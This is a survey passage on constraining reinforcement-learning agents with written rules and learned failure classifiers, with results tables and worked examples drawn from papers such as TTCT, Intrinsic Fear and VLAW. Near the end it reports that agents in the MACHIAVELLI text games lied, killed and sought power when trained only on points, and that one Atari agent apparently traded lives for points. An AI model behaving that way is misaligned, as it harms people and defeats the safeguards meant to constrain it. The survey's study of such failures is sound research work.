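This method can't represent the water rule because the description covers only the current step, so the first touch looks just as bad as the third. A designer could set the budget to 2 by hand, but the system does not take the budget from the text, so that setting would be wrong for a rule that allows five touches. No budget would help with "no grass after water". The program that writes the description would have to remember that the agent had touched water earlier and include that in the description.

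### A second opinion for several agents

A threshold on similarity also causes false alarms when a harmless step shares words with the rule. To address this, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, use Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters, to check whether the agent has broken the rule. The system multiplies the similarity by 1 if the model outputs yes and by 0 if it outputs no, so a partial match brings no penalty when the output is no.

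The experiments used teams of two agents, trained in a grid and in a robot task, with three seeds per method. The table shows the results of removing parts of the system in the easiest version of the robot task. Cost is the number of contacts with hazards.

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 11.6 ± 2.1 | 5.8 ± 4.2 |
| Without the yes-or-no check | 5.1 ± 1.5 | 4.8 ± 1.1 |
| Without fine-tuning the encoder | 6.3 ± 3.4 | 10.5 ± 3.9 |
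| Without any text-generating model | 12.5 ± 2.5 | 10.8 ± 3.7 |

Without the check, the agents lost more than half of their reward and had only slightly fewer contacts, a difference well within the spread between seeds. False alarms should have this effect, since they penalise useful movement without preventing much harm. With the text-generating model removed altogether, similarity alone also set the cost, but the encoder received the rule in its original wording, and contacts nearly doubled. The condensing step therefore seems to matter here as well.

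With four agents in the hardest version of the robot task, predicted costs led to about as many contacts as true costs, or slightly more. In a few cases they led to better results, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had wrongly accepted some risky but high-reward moves. Lou and colleagues attributed similar unexpected results to the opposite error. Neither group supports its explanation with a count of the errors made during training. The system judges each step separately, so adding agents does not help it count visits.

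### Comparing the rule with the whole trajectory

TTCT, the system in *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), compares the rule with the agent's trajectory so far. A transformer turns the observations and actions up to step $t$ into one embedding, and BERT, a language model, embeds the rule. Training resembles CLIP's, with trajectories in place of pictures. The two embeddings should be similar when the trajectory breaks the rule and dissimilar when it doesn't. One trajectory can break several rules, so the loss allows several correct matches in a batch.

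A second loss teaches the model when the violation happens. Each training trajectory stops at step $T$, the first moment at which it breaks its rule. A softmax over the steps turns the similarities into shares $p_t$, and the loss is

$$L_{\text{within}} = -\frac{1}{T}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log(1 - p_t) + \log p_T\right)$$

The loss is lowest when all the similarity is on the last step. For the water rule, the model has to give a low score after the first and second touches and a high score after the third. The agent may be standing in water all three times, so the model must use the history to score them differently.

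A warning at the third touch comes too late to teach the agent which earlier steps used up its allowance. TTCT therefore also gives each earlier step a small cost $\hat c_t$. One layer predicts these costs from the history and the rule, while another predicts a total $\hat C$ from the rule alone. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{cost}} = \left(\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \hat c_t - \hat C\right)^2$$

During policy training, the cost is 1 if the similarity reaches a threshold and $\hat c_t$ otherwise. The table compares the three systems on the water rule, assuming each works as intended. The first two TTCT values are invented.

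| Event | Breaks the rule? | Hazard-World | Lou and colleagues | TTCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First touch | No | cost 1, one visit left | cost 1 | cost 0.1 |
| Second touch | No | cost 1, none left | cost 1 | cost 0.3 |
| Third touch | Yes | cost 1, one over budget | cost 1 | cost 1 |

In an example from Dong and colleagues, the rule allowed the agent to touch lava eight times. The step cost was near zero on bare floor, higher on lava and highest at the eighth touch, when one more would break the rule. In another example, the rule forbade crossing grass after lava. TTCT flagged the grass that the agent crossed after reaching lava, but not the grass it crossed before.

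These patterns are encouraging, but the loss doesn't require them. Both $\sum \hat c_t$ and $\hat C$ are predictions, and neither is tied to a measurement of danger, so the loss would also be zero if both shrank to zero. The extra cost on lava must come from what the model learned while matching trajectories with rules, so the two examples can't show that a similar pattern will appear for every rule.

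### Why predicted costs beat true ones

TTCT caught 98% of violations in a test on stored trajectories, and 81% of its alarms were correct. Its accuracy was also 98%, but this is less impressive because a model that never raised an alarm would have been right about 92% of the time. The three figures together imply that only about 8% of the test pairs were violations.

Dong and colleagues then trained agents with three constrained algorithms in the Hazard-World grid and SafetyGoal. CPPO-PID is a version of PPO-Lagrangian with a steadier multiplier. FOCOPS first solves for the best permitted policy and then fits the network to it. The table shows the share of episodes with a violation, followed by the average reward in brackets.

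| Task and algorithm | True cost | TTCT without step costs | Full TTCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 61% (2.71) | 56% (2.57) | 28% (2.70) |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 40% (2.00) | 52% (2.00) | 28% (2.01) |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 58% (1.53) | 43% (0.79) | 48% (1.52) |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 26% (0.22) | 35% (−0.62) | 19% (0.23) |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 35% (0.35) | 29% (−0.08) | 11% (0.36) |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 41% (−0.63) | 23% (−0.63) | 10% (0.02) |

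Agents trained with the full system had fewer violations than those trained with the true cost in all six comparisons. Their reward was higher in four comparisons and only 0.01 lower in the other two. The true cost is zero until the agent breaks the rule, which ends the episode, so the agent gets one late signal for a long series of actions. TTCT's step costs arrive earlier, which explains how it can do better even though its predictions can't be more accurate than the true cost. Without the step costs, TTCT's agents had fewer violations than the true-cost agents in four comparisons and more in two, and they usually earned less reward in the robot task. The predicted violations are therefore roughly as useful as the true ones, and the step costs account for most of the advantage.

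The true cost was also a weak baseline. Plain PPO, which ignores the rules, broke them in 32% of the robot episodes, a lower rate than two of the three algorithms trained on the true cost. A designer who can write a program to detect the third touch can easily add a small penalty for the first and second. Comparing TTCT with that version would be fairer, but the study doesn't do so.

Even with TTCT, the safest grid agents broke their rule in more than a quarter of episodes. As trajectories grew longer, the model at first got better at detecting violations, then slightly worse. The researchers attribute the decline to the transformer's difficulty with distant information. A rule that spans a robot's whole working day would be much harder than the ones tested here.

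### Labels and new wordings

All three systems still need hand-written code. Dong and colleagues collected trajectories from a random policy and wrote a program that filled in templates to state which rules each trajectory broke. They therefore had to define in code what counts as too many touches or the wrong order. This moved the coding work from the cost function to the training data, which saves effort only if the model can later handle rules that the program does not cover.

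| System | Labels it learns from | Past events it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-World | True forbidden squares and budgets | Visit counts and order |
| Lou and colleagues | Pairs of rules, marked as alike or different | None |
| TTCT | Trajectories paired with the rules they break | Visit counts, order and running totals |

The running totals come from rules such as one that gives the agent 20 health points and subtracts 3 for lava and 2 for grass. Hazard-World's interpreter can't represent these different penalties because its mask only marks each square as forbidden or not.

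Hazard-World provides the clearest test of new wordings, since people wrote the texts and the researchers kept a fifth of them out of training. However, the test covers only new ways to state familiar rules, because the underlying rules were the same in both sets. TTCT's test is easier. Dong and colleagues divided the pairs of trajectories and rules at random, and with only a little over 200 rules, most of the wordings in the test probably also appeared in training. They also applied the trained model, without fine-tuning, to LavaWall, a different grid with lava. Agents using the model broke the rules about as rarely as agents trained on the true cost, which shows transfer to a new map rather than to new wordings.

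A model that uses history handles some partial matches better than a picture score does. It can accept a permitted first touch, or two events in the harmless order, even though both involve the same objects as the violation. But it can still miss an event that is missing from its input. If the template has no word for broken glass, Lou and colleagues' encoder can't match a rule about glass, however well it encodes the rule.

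### From grid worlds to robot arms

Later work on robots often enforces the rule separately from the policy. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a filter that uses camera images and a written constraint to check each action before the robot carries it out. They found that adding a constraint to the instructions of a pretrained robot policy can have little effect on its actions, which is a reason to enforce the constraint separately.

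The filter works with a margin $h(s)$, which is negative when state $s$ breaks the constraint. The value of a state is the worst margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{h(s),\; \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the next state. If the margins along the safest path are 4, 2, −1 and 3, the value is −1. Adding them up would give 8 and hide the failure. The filter estimates this value for the proposed action and allows the action if the estimate is high enough. Otherwise it samples alternatives and picks the passing one closest to the proposal.

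Tabbara and colleagues tested the filter on picking and placing objects, wiping a table and stacking blocks. It reduced violations and transferred partly to constraints that were not used in training, as long as they belonged to the same families as the training constraints. The filter's input is the current observation, so it could enforce "do not touch the cup" but not "do not touch the cup more than twice" unless a designer added the count.

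For a fixed obstacle, a program can calculate the margin from positions. For spills and unstable stacks, the researchers instead tested eleven vision-language models as judges, using images from 5,000 simulated trajectories, 89% of which contained a violation. They counted any disturbance of a protected object from its initial state as a failure. A single image can show that a cup has fallen over, but not that it has moved ten centimetres, because the image doesn't show where the cup started. The researchers therefore also tested the models on short sequences of images.

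*From Words to Safety* (2025) takes a similar approach for robots that move through changing surroundings. It parses each written constraint into a template and passes the result to a safety filter. The paper criticizes most language-based reward methods for treating safety as a soft penalty instead of a strict requirement.

### Leaving the counting to logic

Language agents, which act by writing text or calling software, face the same kind of prohibitions. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) applies the idea to them with a function that turns a rule such as "Do not reveal private data" into a cost for training. But many rules for these agents concern the order of actions. For example, a shop must not ship a product before it has confirmed payment.

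Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, tested whether language models can judge such rules from a log of an agent's actions. In controlled experiments, accuracy fell markedly as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. Their alternative uses a language model only to label what happens at each step, such as "the agent touches water". A program then applies the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. With $w$ for a touch of water, □ for "from now on" and ○ for "at the next step", the water rule becomes

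$$\varphi_0 = \Box\,\neg w, \qquad \varphi_1 = \Box\,(w \to \bigcirc \varphi_0), \qquad \varphi_2 = \Box\,(w \to \bigcirc \varphi_1)$$

The program starts with $\varphi_2$, which allows two touches. It rewrites the formula as $\varphi_1$ after the first touch and as $\varphi_0$ after the second, and a third touch makes the formula false. The number of steps between touches doesn't matter, because the program needs no history beyond the current formula.

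Even small models using this division of labour matched or beat the largest models judging alone in tests on delivery planning, cooking and science tasks, with 40 runs per method. But the comparison somewhat favours the logic, because Alamdari and colleagues took the correct answers from the same monitor with perfect labels, while the judges worked from sentences. If an agent stands in water for two steps, the formula above counts two touches, but a judge could reasonably count one and lose a point.

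The logic also can't correct wrong labels. If the labelling model detects each touch of water 95% of the time, it detects all three only 86% of the time, and a single miss hides the violation. False detections also accumulate over an episode. If the model wrongly reports a touch on 1% of dry steps, an agent that touches water twice in a 100-step episode, as the rule allows, has a 63% chance of a false alarm.

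Enforcing a rule with a program can prevent more violations than stating it clearly. *MetaAct* (2026) compares the two with agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and in a text-based science environment. Adding the rule to the prompt barely changed the violation rate in WebShop (0.39, against 0.40 without it) and left it at 0.70 in the science tasks. When a program blocked actions that broke the rule, the rates fell to 0.01 in WebShop and 0 in the science tasks. The researchers measured violations with the same program that did the blocking, so these near-zero rates are close to guaranteed and less informative than the prompt's failure.

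*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports 100% conformance for a system that translates rules about the order of actions into formal logic and only lets the agent generate actions that satisfy them. Language models can also draft the formal rules from written policies, so a designer may not need to know the notation. However, conformance here means obeying the formal rule. If the policy lets the agent touch water twice but the drafted rule allows three times, the agent can touch it a third time and still score 100%.

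## Classifiers trained on examples of failure

A written rule works only if someone can put the failure into words. "Do not touch the water" is easy to write, but few people could define a clumsy grasp or reckless overtaking precisely enough for a program to check. People can usually recognise these failures, though, and a classifier can learn from the examples they label. A designer can then subtract the classifier's failure score from the reward. Unlike Hazard-World's interpreter or TTCT, the classifier doesn't take a prohibition as input, so it needs new examples to cover a new kind of failure.

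### Penalising the steps before a catastrophe

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) used a classifier to stop agents from repeating catastrophes. The agents learned by deep Q-learning, in which a network uses a store of past experience to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$. A large penalty for crashing works at first. But once the agent stops crashing, new experience pushes the old crashes out of the store, the estimates for states near a crash drift, and the agent starts crashing again.

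Intrinsic Fear adds a second network, $F$, which estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next $k$ steps. After each catastrophe, the system copies the last $k$ states into a permanent danger store, and earlier states go into a safe store. $F$ trains on equal numbers from the two stores, labelled 1 and 0. Its output then lowers the target towards which Q-learning moves its estimate:

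$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight, the fear factor. If the step ends in a catastrophe, the target is $r - \lambda$.

In one test, a player walks along a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each step earns a reward equal to the position, and walking off either end is fatal, so the highest rewards are next to a drop. The table shows a player at 0.95, with the paper's fear factor of 40 and invented values for $Q$ and $F$.

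| Step | Reward | Best later return | Output of $F$ | Target without fear | Target with fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.95 | 49.5 | 0.05 | 50.45 | 48.45 |
| Right | 0.95 | 50.0 | 0.30 | 50.95 | 38.95 |

Adding $F$ makes the player turn back instead of stepping towards the drop. A fear factor of 0.5, which the researchers used for Atari games, would subtract only 0.025 and 0.15, and the player would still step right. The factor therefore has to suit the size of the returns.

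On the hill, every agent with Intrinsic Fear stopped falling within 14 runs, while ordinary Q-learning kept failing. Intrinsic Fear also raised the score in all three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. It reduced deaths in Asteroids, but the death rate in Seaquest stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the Seaquest agent found a way to trade lives for points. The paper doesn't give the number of training runs for the Atari games.

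The choice of $k$ matters because the warning must come early enough for the agent to act. When the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, a short $k$ sometimes produced a classifier whose output rose above zero only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. On better runs the output was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent a gradual warning. The researchers settled on a $k$ of 20 steps for this task.

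The paper also proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its time in danger states, a perfect fear model with fear factor $\lambda$ lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this limit is 0.005 at a fear factor of 0.5 but 0.4 at a factor of 40. The guarantee is therefore weak when the best policy has to work close to danger and the fear factor is large.

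Training on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states also inflates the classifier's output. Suppose only 1% of the states the agent visits are dangerous. A state equally typical of the safe and dangerous examples gets an output of 0.5, although its true chance of being dangerous is about 1%. An output of 0.9 corresponds to about 8%. The output can still rank states correctly, but an agent penalized in proportion to it will be more cautious than the real risk warrants.

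### Harmful acts in text games

Intrinsic Fear needs a simulator that reports each catastrophe. In a text game, the harm may be a theft or a murder that leaves the player's score unchanged or even raises it. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) built a test from 25 commercial text adventures of the 1980s. Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and labeling each morally relevant event with a severity from 1 to 3. In walkthroughs by human experts, 17% of the actions that earned points were immoral by these labels.

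The researchers kept the labels for evaluation. To guide the agent, they used RoBERTa, a language model, fine-tuned on people's moral judgements of short everyday scenarios. It reads a sentence such as "I take the wallet." and returns a score $f(a)$ for how immoral the action is. The agent, which otherwise chooses the action with the highest $Q$, uses this instead:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - 10 \cdot \mathbf{1}\{f(a) > \tau\}$$

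If an action has a $Q$ of 3 and its score exceeds the threshold $\tau$, the penalty lowers its $Q$ to −7, so the agent will almost always choose another action.

The table compares this ban with other ways to use the score. Harm is the total severity of acts against others in an episode. Each method played 25 games from five starting points.

| Method | Source of the judgement | Harm | Game completed |
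|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | none | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Score subtracted without a threshold | language model | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Penalty of 0.5 in the reward | language model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Ban above a threshold | language model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty of 0.5 in the reward | true labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Ban | true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The ban reduced harm by 39% with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, with less harm in 23 games, but its table shows 39% and 22 games. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the total reduction.

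The small loss of progress is weak evidence, because no agent completed even 4% of the games on average. The experts who finished them had a harm score of 14, so an agent good enough to finish might have to choose between harm and points much more often. The gap between the language model and the true labels shows how much harm the classifier missed, perhaps partly because it reads only the action. "I open the valve." sounds harmless whether or not someone is standing below. A penalty in the reward can take the consequences into account, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, but only after the agent has acted.

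Pan and colleagues' MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023) extended the test to 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenarios, with labels for lying, killing, seeking power and other conduct. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical safeguards achieved the most goals and behaved unethically most often. Pan and colleagues also trained agents with an "artificial conscience", which lowers $Q$ for harmful actions much as the ban in Jiminy Cricket does.

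Later work tried to correct an agent after training. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained a separate classifier for each kind of harm and mixed its preferences with the agent's:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

If the agent would lie with probability 0.8 and the classifier's share for that action is 0.1, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ lowers the probability of lying to 0.45. The designer can change $\alpha$ without retraining anything.

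The tests covered ten of the games, with ten playthroughs per agent. Points are a percentage of those available, and harm is scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points only | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Artificial conscience in training | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
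| Classifier added later, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Classifier alone, $\alpha = 1$ | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| True labels | 13.1 | 82 | 30 | 34 |

The conscience removed most of the excess violations and kept 93% of the points. Adding a classifier later, at $\alpha = 0.5$, cut the points by almost half but reduced total violations only slightly further. The reduction was small partly because the total is averaged over agents that each targeted one kind of harm. The classifier is more useful against a single kind of harm, such as deception, although the agent that relied on it alone earned no more points than random play.

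The killing category had only about 100 positive examples and nearly 20,000 negative ones. Across all the kinds of harm, the classifiers averaged 90% recall and 89% accuracy. At those rates, a killing classifier would catch 90 of the 100 positive examples but also wrongly flag about 2,200 of the negative ones. These false alarms matter less than their number suggests, because the method doesn't ban every choice that scores above a threshold. It compares the choices within a scenario, so a false alarm that raises all their scores equally has no effect.

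### A detector trained on crashes

A collision detector trained on labelled examples did better than one that used only a description of the failure. In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) first used X-CLIP, the video model that had done badly in Crafter, to score dashcam clips by their similarity to "a car accident is happening". The AUC on 500 collision clips and 500 normal ones was 0.499, no better than chance. They then trained a small adapter and a classifier on the same frozen model, using labelled real driving videos with captions. This detector, VLAAD, reached 0.766, averaged over five runs. Without the captions it reached 0.721, so most of the improvement came from the labelled examples.

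The size of that improvement is uncertain because a classifier could learn to separate the training videos by camera or picture quality rather than by what happens in them. One of the two training collections consists of accident videos and the other of ordinary driving. Some sources in the test set also supply only collisions, including one filmed from truck cabs.

A label for a whole clip doesn't show when the crash happens. VLAAD therefore gives each of the clip's $T$ short snippets a score $z_t$ and combines them:

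$$z = \frac{1}{\gamma}\left(\log \sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{\gamma z_t} - \log T\right)$$

In this formula, $\gamma$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. If one of five snippets scores 4 and the others −4, the average is −2.4, which would hide the crash, but the formula gives about 2.4 at $\gamma = 1$. So during training, the detector can fit a collision label by raising the score of one snippet and leaving the rest low.

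Koran and colleagues built CARLA-Collide, a simulated driving dataset, from crashes that an existing driving system, TransFuser++, caused on its own. The training set has 1,044 collision clips and 46,845 normal ones, and only 26 of the collisions involve pedestrians. The researchers also re-cut each collision clip five times with the impact at different moments, which balances the numbers slightly but adds no new kinds of crash. The detector's AUC was 0.672 in a town left out of training.

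They then fed the score to TransFuser++ as an extra input and fine-tuned the system to imitate expert driving. The table gives averages over three runs on 20 long routes in the unseen town.

| Driver | Route completed | Collisions per km | Driving score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.3% | 1.65 | 4.44 |
| Fine-tuned without a collision score | 38.6% | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| Fine-tuned with a detector trained on whole clips | 36.2% | 1.87 | 4.44 |
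| Fine-tuned with the snippet-based detector | 41.9% | 1.61 | 5.07 |

The gain in driving score is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016 in a one-sided test against the original driver, paired by route), but collisions per kilometre fell by only 2%. Using the detector trained on whole clips, whose score stayed high over long stretches, made the driver crash more often than using no score.

These results don't show how the detector would work as a penalty, because a driver that imitates an expert isn't rewarded for reaching the dangerous states that the detector misses.

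### Making failures out of successes

Robot data contain even fewer failures, since most collections consist of successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures from these demonstrations. They kept some videos but changed the instruction, so a robot putting an apple in a bowl became a failed attempt to put it on a plate. They also cut videos short, before the apple reached the bowl. This produced 54,135 examples with progress scores from 1 to 5.

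Two models trained on the resulting dataset, with four and eight billion parameters, ranked first and fourth among 22 vision-language models on 2,831 human-checked episodes. A real robot did better when trained on the larger model's scores than on those from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as when trained on human scores. In three simulated tasks, robots trained with more accurate reward models also succeeded more often (r = 0.83). In Crafter, by contrast, accurate matches on stored clips still gave a harmful reward. The difference may be because the simulated robots started from a policy already trained on demonstrations, so they may have strayed less from familiar states.

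A demonstration can accidentally satisfy its changed instruction. For example, if the robot in the video moves an apple and the new instruction is "move the apple", the robot has succeeded. For this reason, *CounterAlign* (2026), which also relabels demonstrations, treats some of its altered examples as unlabelled instead of wrong.

A more serious limit of relabelling for safety is that the robot in the video still moves competently, so the examples show unfinished tasks but no broken cups or trapped fingers. A model trained on them could learn to detect an unfinished task but still miss a dangerous movement.

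Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, provide evidence that real failures matter as training data. They trained a world model to predict video of a robot arm's actions, then replayed 50 recorded interactions in it, 20 of which had failed in reality. When fine-tuned on expert demonstrations alone, the model showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. When fine-tuned on the robot's own attempts as well, it showed one as a success.

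### Where to set the threshold

VLAW uses this world model to generate practice attempts. Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned on labelled real attempts, classifies each generated attempt as a success or a failure, and the robot learns to imitate those classified as successes. A false "yes" therefore trains the robot to copy a failure. When prompted for a direct yes or no, Qwen3-VL accepted too many failures, so Guo and colleagues accepted an attempt only if Qwen3-VL gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They checked both rules on 40 attempts they had labelled by hand.

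| True outcome | Direct answer: success | Direct answer: failure | Above 0.8: success | Above 0.8: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (22) | 15 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Failure (18) | 8 | 10 | 2 | 16 |

The stricter threshold reduced missed failures from 8 to 2 but raised false alarms from 7 to 12, so the number of correct judgements hardly changed, from 25 to 26. A stricter threshold can only turn acceptances into rejections, so the fall in missed failures does not by itself show that it rejects failures more readily than successes. It rejected 6 of the 8 wrongly accepted failures and 5 of the 15 correctly accepted successes. Rejecting 11 of the 23 accepted attempts at random would remove at least 6 failures about 7% of the time, so even this difference is uncertain.

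The trade-off makes sense for VLAW because more attempts are easy to generate. If 500 generated attempts had the same mix of outcomes, using the direct answer would keep about 188 successes and 100 failures, while using the threshold would keep 125 successes and 25 failures. The robot would lose some good examples, but the share of failures in its training data would fall from about 35% to 17%. After two rounds, the robot's success rate across five kinds of task, with 50 tests each, was 87%, compared with 75% when it learned only from real successes. The study doesn't include a robot trained without the threshold, so we don't know how much of this gain came from the threshold.

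The same threshold could do harm if alarms were used as a penalty. Suppose a success adds 1 to the reward and each alarm subtracts 2. With the direct answer, 7 of 22 successes set off an alarm, so the average reward for a success is 0.36. With the threshold, 12 of 22 do, and the average falls to −0.09, so even a robot that never failed would get more reward by doing nothing.

As with collision frames, the trade-off gets worse when failures are rare. In the 40 attempts, the threshold prevented six missed failures but added five false alarms. The table applies the same error rates to 1,000 attempts, 20 of them failures.

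| Rule | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 9 | 312 |
| Above 0.8 | 2 | 535 |

The threshold now adds about 33 false alarms for each failure it catches. That may be acceptable if the failure is a crushed hand but not if it is a dropped sponge. A designer therefore has to choose the threshold using the failure rate expected in training and the harm each failure causes, neither of which can be determined from a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures.

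### After the policy changes

A classifier's error rates measured before training may not hold once the agent starts to avoid high scores. For example, an untrained car might have 95 rear-end collisions and 5 collisions with cyclists in 1,000 episodes. A classifier that catches 90% of the rear-end collisions and 10% of the cyclist collisions catches 86% overall. The car then learns to avoid rear-end collisions, which fall to 5, but it swerves more and hits 20 cyclists. The same classifier now catches only 26% of collisions, because most of them involve cyclists, and it usually misses those.

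The theory behind Intrinsic Fear bounds the harm from classifier errors for states like those in the training data. In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues add a term that grows with the difference between the states that the old and new policies visit. Even without this term, guaranteeing an error below 10% would take about 32 million labelled states for a classifier with a VC dimension of 1,000, a moderate value for this measure of flexibility.

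Continuing to train a classifier helps if it keeps getting new labels. Intrinsic Fear adds the states before every new catastrophe to its danger store, so the classifier can learn about a new kind of crash, but only after the agent has crashed. That is acceptable in a simulator that reports every collision. VLAW fine-tunes its judge only in the first round, although the attempts in the second round come from a different policy. The researchers label each new batch of real attempts for success, so they could use those labels to check whether the judge has become less accurate and to retrain it.
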